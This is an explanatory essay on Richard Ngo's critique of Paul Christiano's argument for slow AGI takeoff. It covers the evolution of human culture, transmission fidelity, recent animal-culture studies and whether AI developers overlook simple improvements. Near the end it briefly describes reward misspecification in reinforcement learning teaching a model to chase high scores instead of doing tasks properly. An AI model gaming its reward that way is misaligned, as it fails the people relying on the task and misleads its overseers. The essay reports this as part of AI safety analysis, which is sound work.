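# Richard Ngo's "Continuing the takeoffs debate" on fast and slow AGI takeoff

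## The argument from human evolution and Christiano's reply

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* is a 2020 essay by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, published on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. It examines one argument in a long dispute over how suddenly AI will become far more capable than people. Humans pulled far ahead of other apes within a few million years of splitting from the chimpanzee line, and some writers take this as evidence that AI will make a similar leap. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) contains an influential reply, which Ngo set out to evaluate and criticise because he thought it had received disappointingly little scrutiny. Someone on the forum LessWrong had also noticed this in 2019 and posted a question titled *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, after waiting fourteen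 months for a convincing response and seeing nothing longer than a comment.

### Takeoff and the output test

Takeoff, roughly as the research group AI Impacts uses the word, is the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from modest to overwhelming. A central milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In the book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. Christiano expects takeoff to last only a few years, but he calls it slow because he thinks very useful AI will transform the economy before anyone builds far more powerful AI. Writers also call this view continuous takeoff.

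To make the claim definite, Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world economy produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the intervals could overlap, almost any one-year doubling would satisfy the test, since the four years around it would normally contain a doubling too. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

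An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, because 1.19 to the fourth power is roughly 2. An eight-year doubling requires growth of about 9% a year, a two-year doubling 41%, and a one-year doubling 100%. At 3% a year, close to the world economy's growth rate in recent decades, doubling takes about 23 years. So even a "slow" takeoff includes several years of growth at around six times the ordinary rate, followed by faster growth.

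A calculation in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how steep a slow takeoff can be. Suppose that AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so total output is the sum of the two, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1 unit, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 unit to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81 of a unit and the total was about 1.01. AI alone therefore almost doubles the economy over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. The takeoff still counts as slow, even though AI can go from about 1% of human output to 100% in four years.

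Fast takeoff, or discontinuous takeoff, is the view that AI jumps to overwhelming capability with little transformation of the world beforehand. Its best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Discontinuous" is used more loosely here than in mathematics. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement. If a measure has been improving by 5% a year, an invention that improves it by 63% at once is a ten-year discontinuity. Christiano gives fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

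### The evolutionary argument

Ngo begins from a simple version of the argument. With its unstated premise written out, it runs:

1. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago.
2. Since then humans have become much more capable, at a very rapid rate compared with earlier progress.
3. The development of AI resembles evolution in whatever respect made the human rise so abrupt.
4. So AI will probably also, at some point, start becoming more capable at a very rapid rate.

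Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that humans rose quickly. They disagree about the resemblance between evolution and AI development.

The example is awkward for Christiano's general argument for slow takeoff. He reasons that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that it would have nearly as large an effect on economic growth and military power. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample to the claim about effects. They are close relatives of humans and their brains have the same general plan, but they have nothing close to the human effect on the world. If the last system before AGI compares to AGI as a chimpanzee does to a person, it will not be much use, and the world will look fairly normal until AGI arrives. Christiano called this the best argument for fast takeoff, though he thought the analogy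 was weak.

Yudkowsky (2013) had already given a fuller version of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks how much more intelligent a mind becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrates this with the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons produced by each neutron in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Yudkowsky uses hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) as part of his evidence on whether the equivalent of k for a self-improving AI would be above or below 1.

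Yudkowsky sees no sign of diminishing returns in the hominid record. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, each should have taken evolution much longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier hominid, to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this comparison is "incredibly oversimplified" and that the returns are hard to quantify.

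Yudkowsky argues that the steady pace does not hide growing difficulty, because evolution itself did not become more effective. Mutation, recombination and selection worked in essentially the same way throughout the evolution of mammals, with no innovation on the scale of the much earlier appearance of sex. He concludes that if this blind and, in several respects, extremely inefficient process could produce large cognitive gains, researchers who can redesign their own minds should produce far larger ones.

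He also doubts that brain size explains much. Human brains are around four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection. If a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn *Australopithecus* into a human, the change would probably have taken much less time than it did. Most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees must therefore lie in algorithms, the procedures by which brains process information. He also considers the brain's energy use, which is roughly 20% of the body's total. If extra thinking had been worth little, better algorithms would have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have led to enough additional surviving offspring to make up for the energy it used.

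Yudkowsky then extends the argument from hominids to self-improving AI. Natural selection applied optimization pressure to hominid brains from outside, and in his reading intelligence rose at least in proportion to the cumulative pressure. A self-improving AI would apply that pressure to itself, and would apply more as it improved. He expects such a system either to stall, because it is too weak to find improvements that matter, or to break through and accelerate. The simple version of the argument omits self-improvement and requires only one period of rapid gains on the way to human-level ability, while Yudkowsky's version requires returns that stay high beyond that level.

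Some of the later debate already appears in Yudkowsky's 2013 text. In section 3.2 he considers whether culture was a one-time gain. Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but humans are also far more numerous and can pass on what they know, so the landing makes a single human brain look more powerful than it is. If the great advantage came from crossing the threshold at which knowledge starts to accumulate, AI cannot repeat the gain by crossing it again. Yudkowsky answers that humans may be barely over the threshold, since AIs could transfer complete skills to one another and run thousands of copies of one brilliant mind. He allows that the first 1% of the ability to accumulate knowledge might be worth more than all the rest, but points out that the printing press came long after speech and writing and yet seems to have brought larger returns than either. He is willing to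 believe that hominids crossed such thresholds, but less willing to believe that so young a species is already 99% of the way over.

In Section 3.6, on cumulative selection, Yudkowsky says selection pressures probably increased over hominid history. This is similar to Christiano's later point. The mechanism of evolution can stay the same for a hundred million years while the traits it favours change. If selection for intelligence strengthened late in hominid history, then it caused some of the rapid late progress, and the record is weaker evidence that further gains in intelligence are easy to achieve.

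### The changing selection pressures argument

Ngo named Christiano's reply the "changing selection pressures argument". Issawiki's page *Changing selection pressures argument* summarises it as the claim that evolution was not optimising for scientific ability or the accumulation of culture during most of hominid history but at some point began to, and that AI development will involve no such switch. Ngo quotes the central passage of Christiano's reasoning in full.

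Christiano argues that chimpanzees' reproductive success depends very little on the abilities that have given humans their advantage, such as making technology, doing science and building up culture. There is some overlap, or evolution would never have produced humans. But selection mostly favored other abilities in chimpanzees, so it would not be surprising if a few simple changes made them much better at these things. Christiano thinks humans are still clearly better at the tasks chimpanzees were selected for, but by a much smaller margin.

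He adds that selection can change direction quickly. As a species and its surroundings change, a skill that made no difference to survival can start to matter a great deal, and a long-neglected skill has plenty of room to improve. Christiano sees nothing similar happening to AI projects. He grants that it often happens while a single system is being trained, because the most rewarding skill to improve can change as an automatic procedure gradually adjusts a neural network's parameters. But he argues that the machine learning community as a whole is trying to build useful systems from beginning to end.

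One objection is that evolution always optimises for fitness, and intelligence and culture have greatly increased human fitness, so evolution seems to have been selecting for them. Christiano replies that a mutation spreads because of what it does for its carriers and their offspring now, so a benefit that arrives many generations later can't help it spread. The benefits of culture also go largely to the group, while selection acts mostly on individuals. An ape that finds a better way to crack nuts and teaches it to its neighbours helps feed its rivals' young as well as its own. Christiano thinks individuals barely benefit from passing knowledge to the next generation, even when the group gains a lot.

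From this he draws the general rule that optimisation produces steady change in the measure it optimises, while other measures can jump. Such jumps are common in technology. A manufacturer that has spent years making a lamp cheaper may suddenly change its colour by switching materials, because nobody was working on the colour. Reproductive success could likewise have risen gradually in the human lineage while the capacity to build a civilisation rose sharply as a side effect. AI developers will optimise for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more steadily. On this view, the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would be nothing like a chimpanzee, because people would have shaped it for useful work from the start. He thought such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

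Christiano also limits how strongly the human case can support the view that intelligence naturally improves in jumps. Let *p* be the probability, judged before looking at human evolution, that his account of selection is right and would produce an abrupt rise even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. The probability of an abrupt rise was then at least *p* if intelligence improves smoothly, and at most 1 if it naturally comes in jumps. Seeing the rise can therefore multiply the odds in favour of jumps by at most 1/*p*. If *p* is one half, the odds at most double, so someone who began at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should end no higher than 33% (1 to 2). The limit is much higher for people who found the account implausible to begin with, since at a *p* of 5% the odds could grow twentyfold.

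In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018), which collects his first reactions to this line of argument, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not see intuitively why evolution's not optimising for scientific and technical ability should explain how hominids got better at it so quickly. His objection has some force, because a fairly small biological change did open up an enormous range of new abilities, whatever selection favoured. Christiano offers a reason why evolution might have reached that change late, but this leaves open whether the path would have been gradual under steadier selection and whether AI developers will apply steadier selection.

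### Ngo's two questions

Ngo divides the reply in much the same place. He attributes two claims to Christiano. One is that humans would have risen far more gradually had evolution favoured cultural ability from the start. The other is that people, unlike evolution, will keep selecting for whatever makes their AIs more capable. He concentrates on culture, leaving technology and science aside, because so much intellectual work consists of absorbing other people's knowledge and building on it. It is also easier to picture proto-culture, an early and limited form of learning from others, than proto-science. He then turns each claim into a question and gives his credence, or degree of belief, that the answer is yes:

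- Could simple changes make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture? 50%.
- Will humans continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs? 30%.

Ngo found it very hard to state either question precisely enough to measure, and the numbers are rough. On the question about animals, he compares three explanations for why other species lack advanced culture. The question about developers is demanding because it says "all", so a single important oversight would make the answer no if it lasted long enough. A yes to that question would plainly support Christiano, but readers of the post disagreed about which side a yes on chimpanzees would help.

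## Could animals have evolved culture gradually?

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates three sets of skills that contribute to human intelligence. General cognitive skills include memory and abstraction, social skills include recognising faces and reading emotions, and cultural skills include language, imitation and teaching. Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general cognitive and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones. He also sees no sign of a simple language in any other animal, even in parrots, which can form words without difficulty. He considers three explanations, and gives his credence that each is the most important one:

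- Advanced cultural skills are not very useful to a species whose general cognitive and social skills are below the human level (40%).
- Evolution does not directly select for advanced cultural skills in such a species (45%).
- Advanced cultural skills are too complex for such a species to acquire (15%).

Christiano's argument holds only if other animals could have developed culture but evolution did not directly select for it. In that case, someone who had bred apes for culture from the start would have seen steady progress. But if culture is nearly useless without almost human memory and social understanding, or too complex to evolve until other skills are in place, the breeder would have seen little benefit for a long time and then a great deal at once. AI developers could see a similar jump even if they consistently aimed for usefulness. Ngo very roughly estimates a combined probability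 of 55% for these two obstacles to gradual culture.

### Copying and group size

Ngo's main reason for thinking that culture becomes useful suddenly is that small gains in transmission fidelity, the chance that a skill passes correctly from one individual to the next, can greatly lengthen the chain of individuals who learn it. Suppose one animal invents a skill, a second copies it, a third copies the second, and so on until a copy fails. If each copy succeeds with probability *p*, the expected length of the chain, counting the inventor, is 1 + *p* + *p*² + ... = 1/(1 − *p*). At 90% fidelity the chain has 10 links on average, at 95% it has 20, and at 99% it has 100. As a species' memory or social skills slowly improved, it would make fewer copying errors, and each further improvement would lengthen the chain by more than the last.

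Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland as suggesting that the usefulness of culture increases exponentially with fidelity. The experiments were computer simulations. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, report an exponential relationship between fidelity and how long a trait survives in a population, not how useful culture is. They credit this result to earlier work. The length of Ngo's chain doesn't grow exponentially with fidelity either, since it is inversely proportional to the error rate.

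The earlier paper, *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010), models how skills spread when young animals copy adults. If each young animal copies one randomly chosen adult, a skill always dies out, because the share of the population with it is multiplied by *p*, the copying fidelity, each generation. Even at 95% fidelity, only about 36% of the original share remains after 20 generations. If each young animal instead tries to copy *n* adults, a skill can persist when *pn* is greater than 1, because each owner of a rare skill then passes it to more than one newcomer on average. With two adults to copy, fidelity must exceed 50%. With ten, a fidelity of about 23% keeps the skill in 90% of the population.

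Enquist and colleagues found that near this threshold, a small gain in fidelity turns traits from short-lived to "virtually immortal". This supports Ngo's intuition, although the sudden change comes at a much lower fidelity than in his example. Enquist and colleagues consider 90% fidelity rare even in humans. Birdsong, one of the most faithful forms of learning known in animals, has an error rate of 15–25% per generation, even after repeated lessons from several tutors.

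Lewis and Laland used a simulation to test whether longer-lasting traits would lead to cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what it inherits. The simulation tracks a group's whole stock of traits rather than individuals. Each group starts with two of ten possible simple traits and goes through 5,000 events. At each event, the group invents another simple trait, combines two traits, modifies one or loses one. The loss rate stands in for fidelity, because a species that copies badly loses traits more often. They varied this rate from 0.2 to 0.7 and ran ten groups for every combination of rates.

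Little culture built up at loss rates above 0.5, and at times some groups had none. A limited amount built up at 0.5, and at 0.4 the number, complexity and usefulness of traits rose sharply. The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30% for combination and 10% for modification. Invention had no significant effect.

The position of the threshold depends partly on how the model works. When losses make up more than half of all events, a group loses traits faster than it gains them, so nothing can build up. Loss was still the most important factor in a second set of runs that varied the rates independently. But Lewis and Laland note that nobody had measured typical copying fidelity in different species. Their result shows that a small change in fidelity could have a large effect, but not whether our ancestors' fidelity was near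 the critical value.

A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to teach than others, such as building a house. Each skill might have its own abrupt threshold, but if a species crosses these one at a time, the number of skills it can pass on, which is what matters, may still grow smoothly. Ngo called this a good point and said his argument was an intuition rather than a proof. He replied that fidelity probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others. For example, if a learner must copy ten steps, the chance of getting them all right is 35% at 90% fidelity per step and 60% at 95%. Hard skills are therefore more sensitive to fidelity, but a species could still acquire them one after another.

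Ngo also suggests that culture might become useful quickly because of group size. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar's work suggests that human brains grew because our ancestors had to handle larger social groups, and culture is plausibly worth more to an animal with more companions to learn from. The condition *pn* > 1 shows how this could work. A skill copied with 30% fidelity dies out if each young animal has three adults to copy, but with four it settles at about 40% of the population. Experiments on people give some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review, reports that cumulative culture is more likely in larger or partially connected groups, and with teaching or language.

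### Why evolution might not have selected for culture

Culture takes more than one participant, so a mutation that made an ape slightly better at speaking would be worthless if no other ape could understand what it said. Trust is also a problem, because a speaker may deceive the listener, and a listener who gets honest information may give nothing back. Ngo grants that these problems might greatly weaken short-term selection for cultural skills.

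Ngo doubts that these barriers are enough to explain the absence of culture in animals, because altruistic behaviour has often overcome similar ones. Altruism can start among relatives and spread from there, and Kevin Laland suggests in his book *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony* that language began this way. Chimpanzees and other animals do behave altruistically. If proto-culture would have been even more useful to them, Ngo finds it hard to see why it didn't emerge.

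Even so, he considers this explanation the most likely of the three, because he can imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection. He would like more examples of evolution missing an important leap. The origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms over 500 million years ago, are plausible examples. Invasive species and runaway sexual selection also produce sudden changes, but Ngo thinks these are better described as changes in what evolution was selecting for.

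*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests another way selection could have held culture back. If the conditions favouring faithful copying are harder to meet than those favouring cruder copying, animals in many species will learn from each other, but few species will accumulate culture.

Ngo finds complexity the hardest explanation to assess. He is unsure, for instance, whether the recursive syntax of language, which lets people put phrases inside phrases, required complex new adaptations or reflects patterns that thought already had. Human infants' ability to acquire language looks very sophisticated to him. If it relied on earlier selection for general cognitive skills, it might have been very difficult for chimpanzees to evolve. He counts this possibility in favour of fast takeoff, since AIs might likewise gain important skills rapidly once they have the prerequisites.

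### What counts as a simple change

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the answer to Ngo's question about chimpanzees was obvious. He argued that there must be simple changes that would make them much better at accumulating culture, because otherwise humans could not have evolved without an extraordinarily lucky mutation that altered 50 things at once. Ngo explained that by "simple" he meant changes that medium-strength selection for proto-culture could produce in a fairly short period, say 100,000 years. That is far shorter than the time since humans and chimpanzees separated.

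Ngo also gave a thought experiment that he considered more intuitive, in which someone repeatedly breeds the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until they build one. He asked whether their progress would be much more continuous than ours was. Ngo leaned slightly towards no, and took Christiano's answer to be yes. He used monkeys because chimpanzees may already be so far along the human path that a sharp jump is unavoidable. Shah also answered yes, at least if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture.

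Shah objected to Ngo's description of the missing culture as an evolutionary oversight. He imagined studying physics for years and then needing abstract algebra for research on general relativity. He would learn algebra much faster than a beginner, so his ability in it would jump while his ability in physics grew steadily. Nobody would say he had overlooked algebra, because he was trying to learn physics. Similarly, evolution was selecting for reproductive fitness, not proto-culture. Shah said he would have had no such jump if he had started with algebra. That point applies to animals only if they could have made early progress in culture without the other skills, which Ngo doubts.

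Ngo replied that culture is eventually very useful for fitness, so evolution can be described either as not optimising for culture or as optimising badly for fitness. Shah accepted that neither description was wrong, but thought the second was a poor guide to what AI developers will do. He made the disagreement more concrete by asking whether a monkey would have more children if a mutation gave it a little proto-culture.

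Simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) suggest that culture often would not evolve gradually. When social learning was already widespread, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once the fidelity of social learning exceeded 85%. When most animals began by learning on their own, which the study treats as more plausible, the threshold rose to nearly 100%. These figures may be too high because the model's assumptions were deliberately unfavorable to social learning. Other models also contain a "fitness valley", in which a species must pass through less successful intermediate forms before it can rely on cumulative culture. The valley is shallower for species that already do more social learning.

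A fitness valley would explain why evolution took so long, as Christiano's argument requires. It would not stop someone from breeding monkeys for culture, because the breeder could select for good copying even when it did not lead to more offspring. But the breeder would still reach the threshold at which skills begin to last, and the amount of culture could jump there even if copying fidelity rose smoothly. So even if Shah is right that a little proto-culture doesn't help a monkey have more offspring, progress under direct selection might not be gradual.

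### Animal culture since 2024

Recent experiments have narrowed the apparent gap between humans and other animals. Some researchers think that apes do not copy techniques from each other and that each ape reinvents them with a little social encouragement. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) tested this on 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push the drawer shut. None managed it in three months, although about 75 balls always lay nearby.

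The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch over 39 two-hour sessions. Fourteen untrained chimpanzees learned the skill, and the order in which they learned fitted the record of who had watched whom. All fourteen had seen at least nine successful attempts. Many others saw far more and still failed, including one named Maggie, who saw 289. Chimpanzees can therefore learn from others what they do not work out alone, but slowly and unreliably. This is how a species with low transmission fidelity would behave, although the researchers tested only one skill and did not look for improvements on it.

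Bumblebees can also learn from others a skill that they don't invent alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab to reach sugar water. Without a demonstrator, no bee in three colonies opened the box, despite 36 hours of access in two colonies and 72 in the third. Demonstrators took about two days to train and needed a temporary reward for the first step. Of 15 untrained bees that each foraged alongside a demonstrator, five learned to open the box, and two of these became proficient. This makes it hard to argue that copying a skill one couldn't invent requires anything close to human general intelligence. The result is evidence against the complexity explanation for imitation, but much weaker evidence against it for language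 or teaching.

Some evidence also suggests that chimpanzee culture has accumulated. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, 2024) compared genetic links between chimpanzee populations with their foraging techniques. According to the University of Zurich's account, the data covered 35 sites and three levels of complexity: no tools, simple tools, and sets of tools used in sequence. In the Congo region, for example, chimpanzees dig a tunnel to a termite nest with a strong stick, then fish for termites with a plant stem they have chewed into a brush.

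These toolsets had the strongest links across populations that are now far apart, as we would expect if chimpanzees rarely invented them and migrating females carried them between groups. The evidence is indirect because sticks and stems rot, leaving almost no record. Gunasekaram and colleagues conclude that limited contact between groups allowed only a few cases of cumulative culture. They propose that members of the human genus moved between groups more, which made our ancestors irreversibly dependent on cultural exchange. If so, a change in social life mattered a great deal, which is close to Ngo's suggestion about group size.

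Whether animals have cumulative culture is still a central debate, according to *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science*, a February 2026 review. It cites a study of 50 years of potato-washing by Japanese macaques, which found cumulative culture "at least in a simple form". *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025) gives the example of bighorn sheep that people had moved to new areas. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades and generations their seasonal migrations grew longer and they got better at finding fresh grazing.

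Ngo's remark about the absence of proto-languages also needs some qualification. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, studied how wild bonobos combine calls. In the simplest combinations the meanings add up, so a "tall pianist" is someone who is tall and plays the piano. In a nontrivial combination one part modifies the other, as when "terrible pianist" describes someone's playing and not their character. Scientific American reported that Berthet spent five months in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and noted 300 details of context for each of 700 recordings. The team used these to estimate what the calls mean. Every type of call appeared in at least one meaningful combination, and three combinations were nontrivial.

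The University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* infers that our ancestors were already combining calls extensively at least 7 million years ago. If so, one ingredient of language existed long before language itself. That makes it less likely that combining meanings was the difficult step, but three combinations are much simpler than recursive syntax, and the study does not show that young bonobos learn them from others. These animal studies mostly weaken the complexity explanation, to which Ngo gave only 15%. They do little to show whether culture was useless or evolution did not select for it, because none of them measured whether better copying leads to more offspring.

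### Pope and Kulveit on the causes of the human jump

Quintin Pope accepts that human abilities jumped, but argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that the cause was specific to evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of what they learn is lost when they die. Only the slight genetic changes produced by selection pass to the next generation. Human culture let part of each generation's learning survive, and learning within a lifetime is far faster than evolution.

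Pope supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn entered the shared culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. Pope assumes that a brain update is worth about as much as a generation of selection, which he considers conservative.

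On this account, brains improved smoothly, and the jump came when each generation stopped losing nearly everything the previous one had learned. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than running billions of learning steps in each of millions of small models, deleting them, and slightly adjusting the design. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the earlier work would help only modestly. Pope concludes that human evolution should not count as evidence about AI takeoff at all, though he thinks fast takeoff could still happen in other ways, such as through AIs doing AI research.

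Pope defends gradual progress differently from Christiano. He can accept that culture has a sharp threshold, and even that a monkey breeder would run into it, because he denies that AI development has the wasted learning that made the threshold so important.

Jan Kulveit, also an AI safety researcher, called Pope's evolutionary history something between "speculative" and "wrong". Animals have many non-genetic ways to pass on what they acquire, including imitation, parental teaching, chemical signals and lasting changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. He points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, which seems like a lot to devote to imitation. Kulveit finds it suspicious that monkeys already had the neural equipment to pass on learning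 but didn't gain the large benefit it supposedly offers.

He thinks ancestral humans may have used these channels as much as was worthwhile, until some other change made it worth passing on more. One candidate is the point when ideas began to spread to more than one new person on average (*pn* > 1). Culture then became a second evolutionary process, faster than the genetic one, through which humans discovered fire, symbolic communication and trade. Kulveit also imagines a world in which an ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits gains a magic spell that gives a 50% fitness advantage. Our ancestors could have had ample capacity to transmit the string but not have found it. Finding it would then cause a sudden jump, and a similar jump in AI would be harder to rule out.

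The chimpanzee and bumblebee experiments support Kulveit's objection to Pope's claim that genes were the only channel between generations. A reader who replied to Kulveit thought this was a minor correction, since most of the other channels are far weaker than speech and don't allow each generation to improve on the last. This reply supports much of Pope's explanation, but it doesn't justify his confidence that nothing else was involved. Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what caused the human jump, and Kulveit argues that we don't know. But he shares Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution, including about sudden jumps.

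Kulveit also disagreed that AI training leaves little to gain. He suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, then opening a new chat to check whether the model had retained the information, as a person would.

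## Will AI developers overlook simple, powerful improvements?

Even if evolution overlooked a simple change that would have made apes far better at culture, Christiano's argument works only if AI developers avoid comparable mistakes. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests that they might not, either because nobody thinks of a simple way to make AI much more useful or because somebody does and the academic mainstream dismisses it. If either situation lasts for years, AI could improve abruptly once developers adopt the idea.

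Ngo's example is the field's reaction to *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of simple neural networks. The basic unit of such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. A single unit can't even detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. To do so, it must stay off when both inputs are off, so the threshold can't be negative. Each input alone must push the total over the threshold, so both weights must be positive. The two inputs together then give an even higher total, so the unit switches on when it should stay off.

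Adding a second layer of units removes this limit, but the field dismissed neural networks anyway. Interest revived in the 1980s, when researchers popularised a practical way of training several layers, but neural networks didn't dominate AI until the 2010s. The delay was only partly an oversight, since the computers of 1969 were far too slow to train anything like a modern network.

To judge whether researchers would do better than evolution, Ngo asks whether anyone would have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it, and he suspects not. AI developers have the advantage of being able to study humans for hints about what an AGI will need. But people still understand little about how or why human intelligence works, so Ngo thinks developers could easily miss something important.

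### The historical record

Ngo expects Christiano to reply that overlooked ideas rarely cause large jumps in other technologies. AI Impacts searched 37 historical trends, including the size of ships and the power of explosives, for jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten clear cases. That is not a tiny number, but many of the trends were included because somebody already suspected a jump. Researchers in every field miss good ideas, yet the measures people care about usually improve without large jumps.

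Algorithms have a similar history. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) summarises a 2013 study by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware did, and the improvements were fairly smooth over periods of years. Grace warned that the data were noisy and that her choice of areas probably favoured those with fast progress.

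Ngo doubts that we can learn much about modern AI from these precedents. People work out the design details of most technologies, but in machine learning an optimiser, the automatic procedure that sets a network's parameters, works out most of them, and people contribute only at a high level. He thinks this could make jumps more likely in three ways.

### Compute that waits for an insight

Compute, the computing power available for training, has been growing exponentially. If researchers overlook an idea during this growth, they build up an overhang, a stock of unused compute that they can exploit all at once when they find the idea. The size of the resulting jump depends on whether more compute makes an insight matter less, because the two are substitutes, or more, because they are complements.

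Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose first that an AI's performance is the sum of compute and insight, and that one insight is worth 1,000 units of compute. A developer with 100 units of compute who finds the insight raises performance from 100 to 1,100, an 11-fold gain. A developer with 10,000 units raises it from 10,000 to 11,000, only a 1.1-fold gain, and so hardly needs the insight.

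Now suppose that the insight helps the AI use all of its compute better, so that performance rises from *C*^0.3 to *C*^0.5, where *C* is the amount of compute. With 100 units, performance goes from about 4 to 10, a 2.5-fold gain. With 10,000 units, it goes from about 16 to 100, a 6.3-fold gain. A developer who finds the insight early reaches 100 gradually as compute grows to 10,000 units, while one who finds it only at that point jumps from about 16 to 100 in a single step.

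Ngo's best guess is that compute and insight used to be substitutes, because AI systems relied heavily on knowledge people had built in for particular tasks. He thinks they are now more likely to be complements, as researchers have increasingly accepted the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit compute eventually beat methods based on human expertise. Yudkowsky's 2013 report also argues that better hardware raises the returns on better algorithms. Ngo is very uncertain about all this. He suggests comparing AI with fields that directly depend on a resource whose price is falling exponentially, such as those that use DNA sequencing, rather than with technology in general.

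### Opaque networks and unintended abilities

Developers also understand their designs less well than engineers in other fields do. They can't easily tell what a network's parameters do or what the optimiser achieves by changing them. Ngo thinks this makes them more likely to miss an important idea, because their intuitions have little to do with what makes the network work.

This has remained true as AI has improved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the field's many techniques as mostly ways of harnessing a "much simpler and less interpretable process", in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap between performance and understanding partly to developers training systems to do better on the same measures they use to judge progress, which lets them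 improve performance without a mature theory. This supports Ngo's premise but not necessarily his conclusion, because Christiano expects constantly measuring and improving the same thing to keep progress smooth, at least on whatever developers measure.

Even developers who know which abilities they want may not be able to train for them. Good feedback may be hard to provide, the right training environment may be hard to build, or several AIs may not interact in the right way. Ngo calls the result capabilities misspecification, meaning that training produces abilities other than the ones developers wanted. His example was GPT-3, a 2020 language model that OpenAI trained to predict text and that turned out to have many other abilities. If developers build AGI by training on whatever is easiest to measure and hoping the skills carry over, their wish for useful AI won't do much to prevent jumps,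 because useful abilities would arrive as side effects, as Christiano says they did in human evolution.

Christiano had already granted that something like this happens during the training of a single system, but not across the machine learning community. Ngo found that plausible as a description of the past. But he pointed out that failures to make AI do what people intend had also been isolated so far, and that many researchers expect them to become more serious as systems become more general.

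Developers now train models for useful skills more directly than OpenAI did with GPT-3. After a model has learned to predict text, they use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. Anthropic runs thousands of environments for this purpose, according to the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心) in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A mistake in the reward for even one environment can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the task properly. Misspecification has therefore continued, but this example concerns unwanted behaviour and doesn't show that any useful ability arrived suddenly.

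### Selecting for usefulness

Rohin Shah thought Ngo should have asked what people select for, not how cleverly they do it. He would expect a continuous takeoff even if developers were as poor at optimisation as evolution, provided they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness. To change his mind, Ngo would have to show that developers are not selecting for intelligence or the AI equivalent of proto-culture.

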